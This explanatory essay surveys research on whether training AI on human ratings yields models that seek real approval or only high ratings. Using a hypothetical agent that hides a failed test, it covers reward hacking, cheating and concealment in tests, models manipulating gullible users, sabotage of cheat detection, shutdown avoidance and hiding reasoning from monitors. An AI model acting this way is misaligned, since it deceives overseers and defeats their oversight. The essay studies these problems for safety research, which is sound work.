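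An AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making plans cares about diamonds only while making them is the best way to get a high evaluation. Turner doesn't think the problem is that evaluations are a slightly inaccurate measure of what we want. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white diamonds, he expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds, but he doesn't expect this of the AI that wants high evaluations.

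Turner explicitly includes approval-directed agents in his criticism. They choose actions instead of whole plans, so they usually have far fewer possibilities to search, and he expects the problem to be fairly tame if the set of possible actions is small. But if an action can be a three-paragraph description in English, he thinks a smart agent will find and exploit texts that seriously mislead its rater. Even a 200-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives the agent 10⁶⁰⁰ possibilities for a single action, more than it could ever search exhaustively, although nearly all are nonsense.

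Turner also disagrees with Christiano about how much a smarter rater would help. He was about 95% confident that people would not train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and still about 90% confident that they would not do so if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor.

Internal approval direction might seem to stop Arthur from looking for a text that will fool Hugh, since Hugh would reject that step. The objection is that Arthur now wants high ratings for his steps, so he might look for steps that fool Hugh. But that search is itself a step, and Hugh would reject it too. The same reply applies at every further level, as long as Arthur has to consult Hugh before any search.

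However, the consultation has to stop at some level, and some process below that level must suggest the steps that Arthur considers. If that process has learned to suggest steps that score well, it may suggest misleading ones even though Hugh never approved of a search for them. Turner's argument then applies to the process. If it optimises only for scores, it is a grader-optimiser, and it can lead Arthur to fool Hugh even if Arthur follows Hugh's approval at every step he consciously considers.

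### Would an agent with its own values do better?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in an exchange with Turner that Turner's alternative had much the same problem. An agent that really values diamonds still has to predict how many diamonds each plan will produce, and a misleading plan could make that prediction wrong. In both cases, Shah said, something has to detect plans that would trick an evaluator. If the grader could reflect on the plan and give such plans low scores, a grader-optimiser might do well too.

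Turner answered that the two agents would think of different plans to begin with. An agent rewarded in training for getting high scores from a grader would have learned tricks for raising them, and it might naturally think of studying how the grader works. An agent rewarded for obtaining diamonds would have learned about diamonds instead. It might accidentally think of a misleading plan, but it would have no practice in looking for one.

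Shah agreed with much of this but said it made the agent's training history crucial, whereas Turner had mostly been comparing finished agents. The mother would first have to get her son to care about hard work, and she might instead produce a boy who valued challenging work for its own sake and enrolled in harder and harder courses while his grades got worse.

Turner and Shah disagreed less, by Turner's own summary, than his advice to abandon all such schemes might suggest. He rated getting good results from a grader-optimiser as "extremely hard", even after building it as intended, and guessed that Shah would say "very hard". He thought they would both say "hard" for agents with values of their own.

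Turner accepted that an agent with good values can make terrible mistakes. A correspondent suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed this was possible, but said the boy isn't trying to find plans that he will overrate. He also granted that one part of a mind might mislead another. A part that wants luxury goods might propose buying a golden laptop and stress that it would stimulate the economy, to win over a part that wants to help people. Internal approval direction has the same problem, because one part of Arthur could describe a step in whatever way leads another part to predict the highest rating from Hugh.

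The researcher Wei Dai thought Turner was underestimating the danger of ordinary thought. People have real values and consider only a few plans at a time, yet they fairly often invent or join cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search as much as that society does, and so come across dangerous ideas as often. Turner replied that people usually adopt such ideas because somebody else designed them to win converts. Dai thought many came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but that it didn't affect his case against grader-optimisers.

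Dai also pointed out that people who fund charities already have to judge proposals from applicants who want their approval. Nobody concludes that giving grants is hopeless, and funders instead try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner answered that funders have to do this because they live among other people, some of whom want status and power. If funders could design applicants from scratch, they would be foolish to make applicants care only about the evaluations.

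They also disagreed about whether a rater could protect himself by refusing to judge. Turner imagined people with AI assistance who spend 5,000 years evaluating one plan. Because there are so many possible plans, he expected some to impair everyone's judgement and make them return a huge score. Dai said he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely, he would return an error. Turner replied that the plan would defeat any procedure that wasn't perfectly robust.

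This reply seems too quick. The plan can't influence Dai while he isn't looking at it, and he only needs to avoid giving a high rating to a bad plan. Hugh could likewise give 0 to anything he didn't understand. Arthur would then miss the chess sacrifice and many other good actions, but he could no longer get approval for an action just by making it obscure. The remaining errors would be cases like the removed test, where Hugh wrongly thinks he understands.

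Dai also had the practical worry that if careful designers give up maximising, their AI may lose to a competitor's AI that maximises. Turner thought an exhaustive search would be wasteful, because the agent would have to protect its own judgement against the misleading plans it was looking for. Another participant suggested that an agent should consider the consequences of using a given method to generate plans, as well as the consequences of carrying out a given plan. It would then see that scoring every possible plan tends to produce one that fools it, and would choose another method. An agent that cares about diamonds has its own reason to choose another method, but an approval-directed agent would do so only if Hugh disapproved of the exhaustive search or if the agent cared about something besides his rating.

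### Would the failures be harmless?

Even if Hugh's errors can't be eliminated, the resulting failures might be mild. Christiano wrote in 2014 that approval-directed agents seem to "fail gracefully". He considered the apathetic Hugh, whose agent merely does sloppy work, as well as agents that reason badly about their rater and designers who set up the rating process incorrectly. Any of these could be serious for a goal-directed agent, but he thought an approval-directed agent would probably handle them gracefully. He also said that if Arthur were smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem would be that Arthur couldn't use all his intelligence to make excellent plans, which trial and error could fix.

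Turner quotes this last claim to contrast it with his own view. If Arthur wants high ratings, he can use his spare intelligence to find actions that Hugh misreads, but if he only wants to do the job in a way Hugh would approve of, that intelligence may go unused. Christiano and Turner therefore disagree both about what a very intelligent Arthur would be trying to do and about how well Hugh can judge him.

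Another defender of approval direction argued that errors in predicting ratings would almost certainly not make an agent hostile to human interests. On this view, an agent that follows a prediction of Hugh's approval at each step differs from one trained to maximise a reward over time. Only very specific behaviours would involve seizing power in pursuit of a goal, and an agent is unlikely to develop one without strong pressure towards it. The defender expected worse predictions only to make the agent perform worse. A sceptic replied that the design still requires an accurate model of the user and of what it means for him to consider something "at length", so it wasn't clearly more robust than the alternatives.

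For Arthur to fail gracefully in the ten-step illustration, Hugh must be as likely to overrate a harmless option as a harmful one. The illustration assumes this, so when an enormous error decides Arthur's choice, the chosen option is worth 0 on average, the same as an option picked at random. If most options are harmless, Arthur just does something pointless. But if the wildly overrated options had an average true value of −5, an Arthur with 10,000 options at each step would end up at about −50 over the job. Harm and misjudgement often go together, because one way to make a harmful action look good is to hide the harm.

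The design's aim still has supporters. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes describes the hope that such an AI would not lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to, but warns that this "sounds much simpler than it is". In claiming that the design would fail gracefully, Christiano expected Hugh to notice mistakes quickly unless Hugh "deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake". But Hugh can also approve of such actions without meaning to hide anything. When he lets Arthur remove the old failing test, he loses the test that would have shown him the double refund.

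## What motive training on ratings leaves in a model

Whether Arthur's mistakes stay harmless depends largely on what he is trying to do, and so far we have assumed that his designers can choose this. Developers of real systems can't directly choose a model's motive. They score the model's behaviour, adjust the model to make highly scored behaviour more likely, and get whatever motive this produces. The model might come to want real approval, and try to do what its raters would endorse if they understood what it was doing. Or it might become rating-seeking, wanting the rating itself regardless of whether the raters would endorse its behaviour if they understood it.

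### Two motives, one training signal

Suppose the developers train Arthur on jobs like the one for the shop, in which he repairs a program and reports to Hugh. The table shows what he would do with each motive in four such jobs, and the reward he would get, assuming he always knows what Hugh will notice.

| Job | Arthur wants real approval | Arthur wants a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Every test passes | Says so: 0.9 | Says so: 0.9 |
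| One test fails, and Hugh will read the log | Reports the failure: 0.6 | Reports the failure: 0.6 |
| One test fails, and Hugh will read only the report | Reports the failure: 0.6 | Hides it: 0.9 |
| Hugh's own design caused the fault, but he is sure it didn't | Tells him: 0.4 | Blames the old software: 0.8 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.2 |

In the top two jobs, both Arthurs do the same thing and get the same reward, so the developers could train on a million jobs like these without learning which Arthur they had. Statisticians call this an identification problem, where two explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. The bottom two jobs do distinguish the motives, but the rating-seeker gets more reward in them.

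The same holds for any numbers. A rating-seeker that predicts Hugh perfectly takes the highest-rated action in every job, so no other motive can get a higher rating. An agent that wants real approval can at best match it, and only if Hugh never gives his highest rating to something he would reject on a closer look.

Training on ratings won't necessarily produce a rating-seeker. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did before a high reward, rather than comparing finished motives and keeping the one that earns the most. Suppose Arthur hides a failed test with probability p, and hiding it earns him a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.6. In the simplest model, the pressure on him to hide failures more often is proportional to 0.3 × p(1 − p). This is 0.063 if he hides 30% of failures, but about 0.0003, some 210 times less, if he hides one in a thousand. If he never hides one, there is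 no hiding for training to strengthen. So if Arthur starts with a firm habit of honesty, he might keep it for a long time, even though hiding failures would earn him more reward.

### Selecting agents by their behaviour

Christiano came close to this problem in the 2014 essay on Arbital, where he doubted that designers could get an approval-directed agent by testing many candidates and keeping the best. He conceded that scarce data and unreliable behaviour outside the tests would also be problems when selecting an agent with a particular goal. He did not concede this about the designers' lack of control over the agent's inner workings, which is the worry most relevant to real approval. He expected those workings to serve whatever measure of "approval-directedness" guided the search. If the measure is Hugh's rating, the search favours agents whose inner workings are good at getting high ratings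 from Hugh.

Data is less scarce now because a learned reward model can supply any number of ratings, though it copies the raters' mistakes. When Christiano later withdrew his conclusion, he didn't say how to overcome the difficulties. He wrote that his main priority was either to handle this kind of training or to understand exactly what the obstruction was.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

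*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a cleaner version of the obstruction. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that uses those predictions to look for actions that lead to good-looking futures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the picture looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may well contain the information that the cameras will be tampered with, since it needs this to predict the picture. The problem is how to extract that information.

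An obvious method is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the model's internal state. Suppose cameras film a diamond in a vault. People write training questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, about simple situations they fully understand, and score the reporter against their own answers. Two different reporters would get every question right. One is a direct translator, which puts the model's conclusion about the diamond into words, and the other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

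The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator that it is safe. The people writing the training answers would be fooled by the picture, so they couldn't label this case correctly. If they included it by mistake, they would mark the direct translator wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a chatbot trained only on questions that its trainers answer correctly. This training doesn't favor telling the truth over telling people what they think is the truth, so which one the chatbot learns might as well be random.

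One proposal for favoring direct translators over human simulators was to reward reporters for varied answers. A direct translator draws on details that nobody could see in the video, so its answers should be harder to predict. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator can use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. If a person watching would think a closed drawer equally likely to be full or empty, the reporter in effect tosses a coin to choose its answer. Its answers then vary as much as the proposal requires, but they contain nothing the person couldn't have guessed.

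A counterexample shows that a training method doesn't guarantee the direct translator, but it doesn't show that the method would produce the human simulator in practice. That depends on which of the two gradient descent finds more easily, and nobody knows which that is for a model that understands much more than its trainers.

### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, argued in 2022 that training would favour the wrong motive. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research using an ordinary computer. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and is then trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgement. Cotra assumes that Magma takes only the obvious precautions. Its staff reward good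 behaviour, look for bad behaviour and train it away.

By the end, she expects Alex to understand its own situation very well. She compares Alex to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. Alex would then do best by "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and knowingly ignoring what the staff want whenever this conflicts with reward.

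In her examples, Alex can get higher ratings without an elaborate plot. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, Alex would have done better by keeping quiet. She thinks modern raters must have blind spots too. Alex could also neglect whatever people tend to undervalue. For example, cutting a supply chain's reserves can make it look very efficient from day to day but leave it exposed in a rare crisis.

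Magma could respond by improving the ratings, but Cold Takes' *Appendices* argues that each improvement changes the game without giving Alex a reason to stop playing:

- Magma could have better-informed people score Alex's honesty towards less-informed people. Alex would work out who the best-informed available raters are, and act as if they were always watching.
- It could go back and penalise any trick that it discovers later. Alex would then aim for the reward on record after all corrections, and avoid only the tricks that might come to light.
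- It could set traps, such as an apparent chance to hack the website where raters enter their scores. Alex would become more careful. But if it found a security flaw that no human knows enough to recognise, it could be fairly sure that the flaw wasn't a trap.

The last case is the most worrying because it gets worse as Alex learns more. Even if Magma somehow removed every opportunity to get higher ratings by playing the training game, honesty would only be rated equally well.

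Cotra acknowledges that training might produce an honest model even if honesty earns the same reward as deception, or slightly less. Honesty might be simpler than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another. Alex might also learn early on that clever tricks are wrong and keep believing it, as children learn not to steal while adults can still catch them. This is the case of the Arthur who hides one failure in a thousand. Cotra replies that a model which has read about reinforcement learning before it gets any rewards is not much like an innocent child, and might start maximising reward almost at once. Optimists also point out that trained networks often generalise better than theory predicts. Cotra answers that they generalise well at getting high reward, which is what worries her.

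One reader of Cotra's essay thought she had underrated how often reward matches what raters want. The reader argued that not harming people, keeping them happy and not doing things they would later regret almost always earn reward, and expected goals this simple and consistent to make up much of what a model learns. Once the model had reliable ways to please people, it would have little pressure to think about reward itself, except after an operator's error. Cotra disagreed, writing that in basically every complex task a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about the reward and being slightly less than forthright.

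The dispute depends on how often the cases in the bottom rows of the table occur, and the evidence since 2022 favours Cotra. When Smyth and colleagues had agents review files, the agents left something unread in most runs, and four in five of those runs ended in a misleading report. Ordinary work therefore gives models plenty of chances to look better than they are. It is less clear that models are thinking about reward when they take those chances.

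### Reward as a shaping force

In 2022, a few months before his argument about graders, Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, so he doesn't expect a model trained on reward to end up wanting reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably thinking about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those thoughts. If it later learns that the button produces the reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies up.

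Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the robot works only in a blue room, training selects for ending up near blue walls, yet nobody concludes that the robot must want blue walls. In the top two jobs of Arthur's table, honest reporting accompanies reward as reliably as a high rating does. Turner adds that people have a reward system in their brains but mostly don't make its signals their goal. Some neuroscientists know how to stimulate this system directly, and they don't do it to themselves.

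How far this applies depends on the algorithm. Turner had in mind the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use for language models, which adjust a network without the network ever calculating a reward. He accepts that AIXI, which explicitly searches for reward, would pursue it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern disagreed and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

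Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so training can't strengthen thoughts about reward then, and the agent will have other values by the time it learns the concept. But a language model is trained on text about reward before it receives any. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may have learned from that text that clever AIs always seek reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

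Turner also distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking, which broadly means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. An agent might try to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the function that calculates it. Or it might find an unintended way to complete the task, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. Turner thinks nearly all reward hacking seen in real models is of the second kind. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in just 8 of 33,000 trials. He admits, though, that this only tests for tampering with the reward function. No one has a reliable test for an agent that leaves the function alone but still chooses actions for the sake of reward.

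Cotra's claim is closer to Turner's than it seems. She said she was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for itself. Her claim was that the strategy of working out what earns the most reward would prevail, and a model with quite different long-term aims could follow that strategy too. She and Turner still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Cotra thinks that anyone who expects a capable model not to follow this strategy is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent falls short. To be reassured, she would want to see people make such predictions correctly many times, such as predicting that a model rewarded for approaching red objects, and able to recognise red, would approach purple ones instead.

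Turner's account is only partly reassuring for Hugh. Training can strengthen Arthur's tendency to leave out the failed test even if Arthur never thinks about ratings. Such an Arthur doesn't seek ratings and won't look for new ways to fool Hugh, so he is less dangerous than the actor in Turner's argument about graders, but he isn't pursuing real approval either.

### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, treats wanting reward as one of a larger family of motives. Redwood asks which motives would get a model selected, meaning that it behaves in ways that training and testing favour and so ends up doing work in the real world. Redwood sorts models with such motives into three groups. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want something that selection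 would help them get later, such as power. The remaining models have a mix of narrower drives that together score well, which is roughly what Turner expects.

All three behave almost identically in training, so which one training produces depends on other things. Redwood thinks a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a patchwork, because training strengthens it in every task. Schemers have that advantage too, but they also need to reason that they should behave well only while it serves their purpose. Training never exercises that last condition, so it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

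Fitness-seekers can also differ in what they seek. One may want the reward for a whole episode, the stretch of work that earns a shared reward. Another may want only the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a number below 1. These two behave the same way if the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as it usually does for language models. They would behave differently if a rater scored each step separately. A third may pursue influence in deployment, and would give up reward to stay in use.

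The essay's closing list includes a case that fits neither column of Arthur's table. An assistant may sincerely want to do what its user intends, but training has convinced it that users want whatever gets rewarded. If Hugh has rewarded a hundred reports that left out failures, Arthur might reasonably conclude that Hugh doesn't care to hear about them. Arthur would have the right motive but a false belief about Hugh. He would behave much like a rating-seeker until Hugh corrected him, whereas a real rating-seeker would treat the correction as information about what Hugh will penalise.

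### Models that learned to mislead their raters

Experiments on language models soon showed that the misleading behaviour, at least, is easy to produce. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human preferences to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They then asked people to judge within a few minutes whether each answer was right. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try.

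Training on ratings from people who had too little time and knowledge made the models misleading, though no one had told them to mislead anybody. This matches the third row of Arthur's table, with human raters in Hugh's place. It is some evidence for Cotra's view of what ratings reward, but the results would look the same if the models had only picked up a persuasive style.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues instead trained models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a model that helped users make bookings learned to claim success when a booking had failed. In the most troubling result, only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, and the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. Someone who tested it on the other 98% would have found little wrong. Further safety training and automatic filtering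 of bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

A model that treats users differently depending on what each will reward looks more like a model that seeks ratings than one that just has a persuasive style. But training could also have produced two separate habits, one for gullible users and one for everyone else, without giving the model any interest in feedback as such. These models were also small by today's standards, and other language models played their users.

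### How reward hacking spreads

One way to tell a habit from a motive is to test whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained several models to imitate them. The models went on to game other kinds of tasks. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and wrote generous reward functions when allowed to write their own. Tricks learned for poems and functions don't explain those choices. The largest model, GPT-4.1, also developed unrelated faults, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

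These models had copied reward hacking from examples written for them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) instead let a model learn through training that hacking is rewarded. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. One cheat was to stop the program early and signal that every test had passed. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of its general conduct. When given a coding job from the researchers' own project, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage work that would have helped them detect cheating.

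MacDiarmid and colleagues' most informative result about motive comes from inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers tell a model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable or even requested. They told the model that it was welcome to exploit flaws in the tasks. It still cheated in nearly every task, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%.

The two versions of the model did much the same things for much the same rewards, but the actions meant different things in context. A model that cheats against its instructions is learning to be the kind of model that defies people, while one that cheats with permission is not. As the identification problem would lead us to expect, the rewarded behaviour doesn't determine what a model becomes. So developers may be able to influence the motive without changing the rewards.

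*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how this might work. The researchers trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the model always speaks Spanish, it later wrote in English but still in capitals. The instructions already accounted for the Spanish, so training did not have to make it a lasting trait.

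Redwood Research suggests that inoculation helps because it lets well-meaning models earn nearly as much reward as fitness-seekers. If Hugh lets Arthur write whatever gets the best score during training, an Arthur who wants real approval will do so and score nearly as well as a fitness-seeker. Developers can also remove the permission and check whether the model still hacks. But they need to know roughly what they are permitting. Hugh can permit Arthur to exploit mistakes Hugh doesn't know he makes only in very general terms, and whether general permission works as well for such mistakes is an open question.

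### The evidence from 2026

The behaviour persists in more capable models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software (METR, 2026). OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, so METR is unlikely to have exaggerated. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's documentation also acknowledges cheating.

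GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not get a usable measurement of its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting those runs as successes gave over 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A rater who saw only the finished work would have given an estimate closer to the higher figure.

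The Decoder also reports that the model exploited flaws in the testing software, found answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to conceal what it had done. The concealment matters most, because a model that thinks a shortcut is allowed has no reason to hide it. Hiding it suggests that the model had some idea that people would object, so in those runs it probably did not misunderstand what its users wanted.

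But METR was only testing the model, and no reward depended on the result. Turner could say the model was continuing habits that had been rewarded in training. Redwood's essay allows for another explanation, in which a fitness-seeker always acts on the chance that it is still in training, however strong the evidence that it is not. Both explanations predict the cheating, and probably the concealment too.

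In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in computer security attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behavior. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

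This is striking evidence for Cotra's 2022 prediction that capable models would pay close attention to whatever produces their score. An agent that only wanted to finish the task would have found the answers more useful. But an agent may study a scorer because it wants the score, because it treats the score as the definition of the task, or because it needs a good score for some other purpose. Mentions of reward in an agent's reasoning don't settle which motive it has. Turner notes that a model may use the word loosely to mean doing well, or may be repeating what it has read about AIs.

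### Tests that separate the motives

We can learn very little about an agent's motive from ordinary good behaviour, because a competent agent will behave well while someone is watching, whatever its motive. We can learn more when it behaves badly. If Arthur knows that a test has failed and that Hugh would want to hear about it, but hides it anyway, then real approval isn't guiding him in that job, though we still don't know what is.

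To find out which motive training has left in a model, developers have to arrange situations in which the candidate motives lead to different choices. Turner proposes giving the model a choice between completing the task and getting more reward without completing it. He would count the model as a reward-seeker if it took the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and did so by trying to influence the reward itself. The model must also not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so.

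Redwood Research describes a similar "honest test". The developers give the model control of its own weights and training in a sealed environment, truthfully tell it so, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about present reward should do this even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. A model that wants influence in deployment would decline, and so would a schemer, so declining doesn't show that a model is well-meaning. The test may also miss a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer.

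A natural test of whether Arthur wants real approval is to let him decide how much Hugh knows. Before Hugh rates the repair, Arthur may send him the test log, which will lower the rating from 0.9 to 0.6. Arthur has a reason to send the log if he wants real approval, and a reason to withhold it if he wants a high rating. Taylor and colleagues gave their models a test of this kind by letting them choose their graders, and the models failed it. But if Arthur suspects that someone is also rating his decision about the log, he will send it under either motive, which returns the developers to the case in the second row of the table.

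Developers who find a rating-seeker must also choose whether to use the model anyway, fall behind their competitors, or train it until it passes the test. Redwood warns that training against the test may teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve the next honest offer, or may favour models that seek influence and so take care not to be noticed. It suggests that developers keep some of their best checks out of training so that they can still use them for testing. If training keeps producing misaligned models, developers will keep finding them with those checks and will face growing pressure to train against the checks too.

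## Training on the reasons as well as the results

Hugh can't approve every calculation inside a neural network, but he can read its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Rating that text is the nearest practical counterpart to Christiano's idea of approval for approved reasons, because Arthur's reward then depends on how he arrived at his report as well as on the report itself. The comparison fails if the reasons Arthur writes down are not the ones he acted on.

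### Rating each step

Suppose a pupil has to count the eggs in a box with two rows of two. She adds the number of rows to the number of eggs in each row and gets four. Her answer is right, but her method will fail on a box with three rows of four. A teacher who marks only the answer rewards the bad method, which marking each step would avoid. In machine learning, these two ways of marking are called outcome supervision and process supervision, respectively.

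*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives exact definitions. An outcome reward model takes a question q and a response x, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct:

p = ORM(q, x).

A process reward model judges one step, xₜ, given the question and the steps before it:

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ).

A program can label final answers by comparing them with an answer key. Labelling steps takes someone who can follow the working.

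*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right, and it needed fewer labels. The models needed process feedback, or something that approximated it, to get the working right as well. The researchers recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Hugh's rating of a finished report is not a complete measure, so on this advice he should rate Arthur's steps.

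Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had a small model write between 1 and 200 solutions to each maths problem, then trained three series of reward models on the same solutions. The first series learned from a large process reward model's verdict on each step, the second from that model's verdict on each whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer. The series trained on step verdicts did best at every amount of data. Verdicts on whole solutions also beat the final-answer check, which passes any solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), process supervision reached 78.2% on MATH, a collection of competition-level problems.

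If rating steps only moved the rater's errors from the whole solution to its steps, we might expect the two series that learned from the large model to do about equally well. They didn't, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. Part of the advantage may just come from having more feedback, since ten verdicts on ten steps contain more information than one verdict on the whole solution. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because the rater can see whether a line of algebra follows from the lines above it without knowing where the solution is heading, while Hugh can't judge "delete this line from the test file" that way.

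### When the step grader is wrong

People who can label steps are expensive, so a learned model usually does the grading during training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on such a grader's scores can earn more reward by exploiting the grader's systematic flaws, without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that the graders then available typically failed on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and did worse than language models asked to criticise each step. This is the one-level-down objection in practice. In the ten-step job, the outcome depended on s, the size of Hugh's errors about steps. For familiar school mathematics s seems to be small, but it grows as the problems get harder, and a long training run tries far more than three options at each step.

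Another difficulty arises when the model is an agent doing a job. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate its worth from the eventual outcome. This defeats the purpose of rating steps, because a grader trained on these estimates is again judging each step by its contribution to the final rating, which Christiano wanted to avoid where possible. If Arthur deletes a failing test and his report then earns 0.9, the grader will learn that deleting the test was a good step.

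Much of the later training in mathematics and programming rewards only final results that a program can check, so it uses no learned grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applies this kind of check to individual steps, using a program to confirm that each step's inputs and outputs match their declared types. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to think before judging whether a whole solution is right. Only the final verdict is rewarded, but the model also gets better at finding bad steps. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step-by-step grading to laboratory protocols, judging each step and, separately, the whole protocol.

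None of these checks was designed to find out why an agent took a step. A program can confirm that Arthur's edit left a valid test file, but it can't confirm that he made the edit to hide a failure.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Hugh might learn Arthur's motive by reading Arthur's chain of thought. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't easily observe that process, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in behaviour. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. If it supports each answer with a different kind of argument, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. Another sign of unfaithful reasoning is that it shifts towards an answer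 hinted at in the question.

Other researchers have altered the reasoning itself. In experiments on Claude models described in *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut the reasoning short, reworded it, or added mistakes to it. If a model gives the same answer despite an added mistake, it was probably not relying on that reasoning.

Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests in 2025, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* still found them "not entirely faithful". *Lie to Me* reviews another experiment, in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable models without that training. That experiment used only one kind of hint, which played on the model's tendency to agree with the user. Faithfulness also varies with the task and how the reasoning is laid out. Hugh can therefore learn little from a score on one set of quiz questions about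 how far to trust Arthur's account of a software repair.

Hugh needs to see enough of Arthur's reasoning to predict whether Arthur is misbehaving, but not a record of every calculation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses "monitorability" in roughly this sense. Reasoning that looks faithful can still be hard to monitor. If Arthur writes "the test file is long, so I'll remove the monthly refund test", every word may be true, but he has left out that the test was failing.

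### Keeping the graders from reading it

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that penalising a model's bad reasoning can teach it to conceal that reasoning while the bad behaviour continues. If Hugh marks Arthur down whenever Arthur's reasoning reveals a bad plan, Hugh may end up approving of the reasons he reads and losing his best evidence of the real ones.

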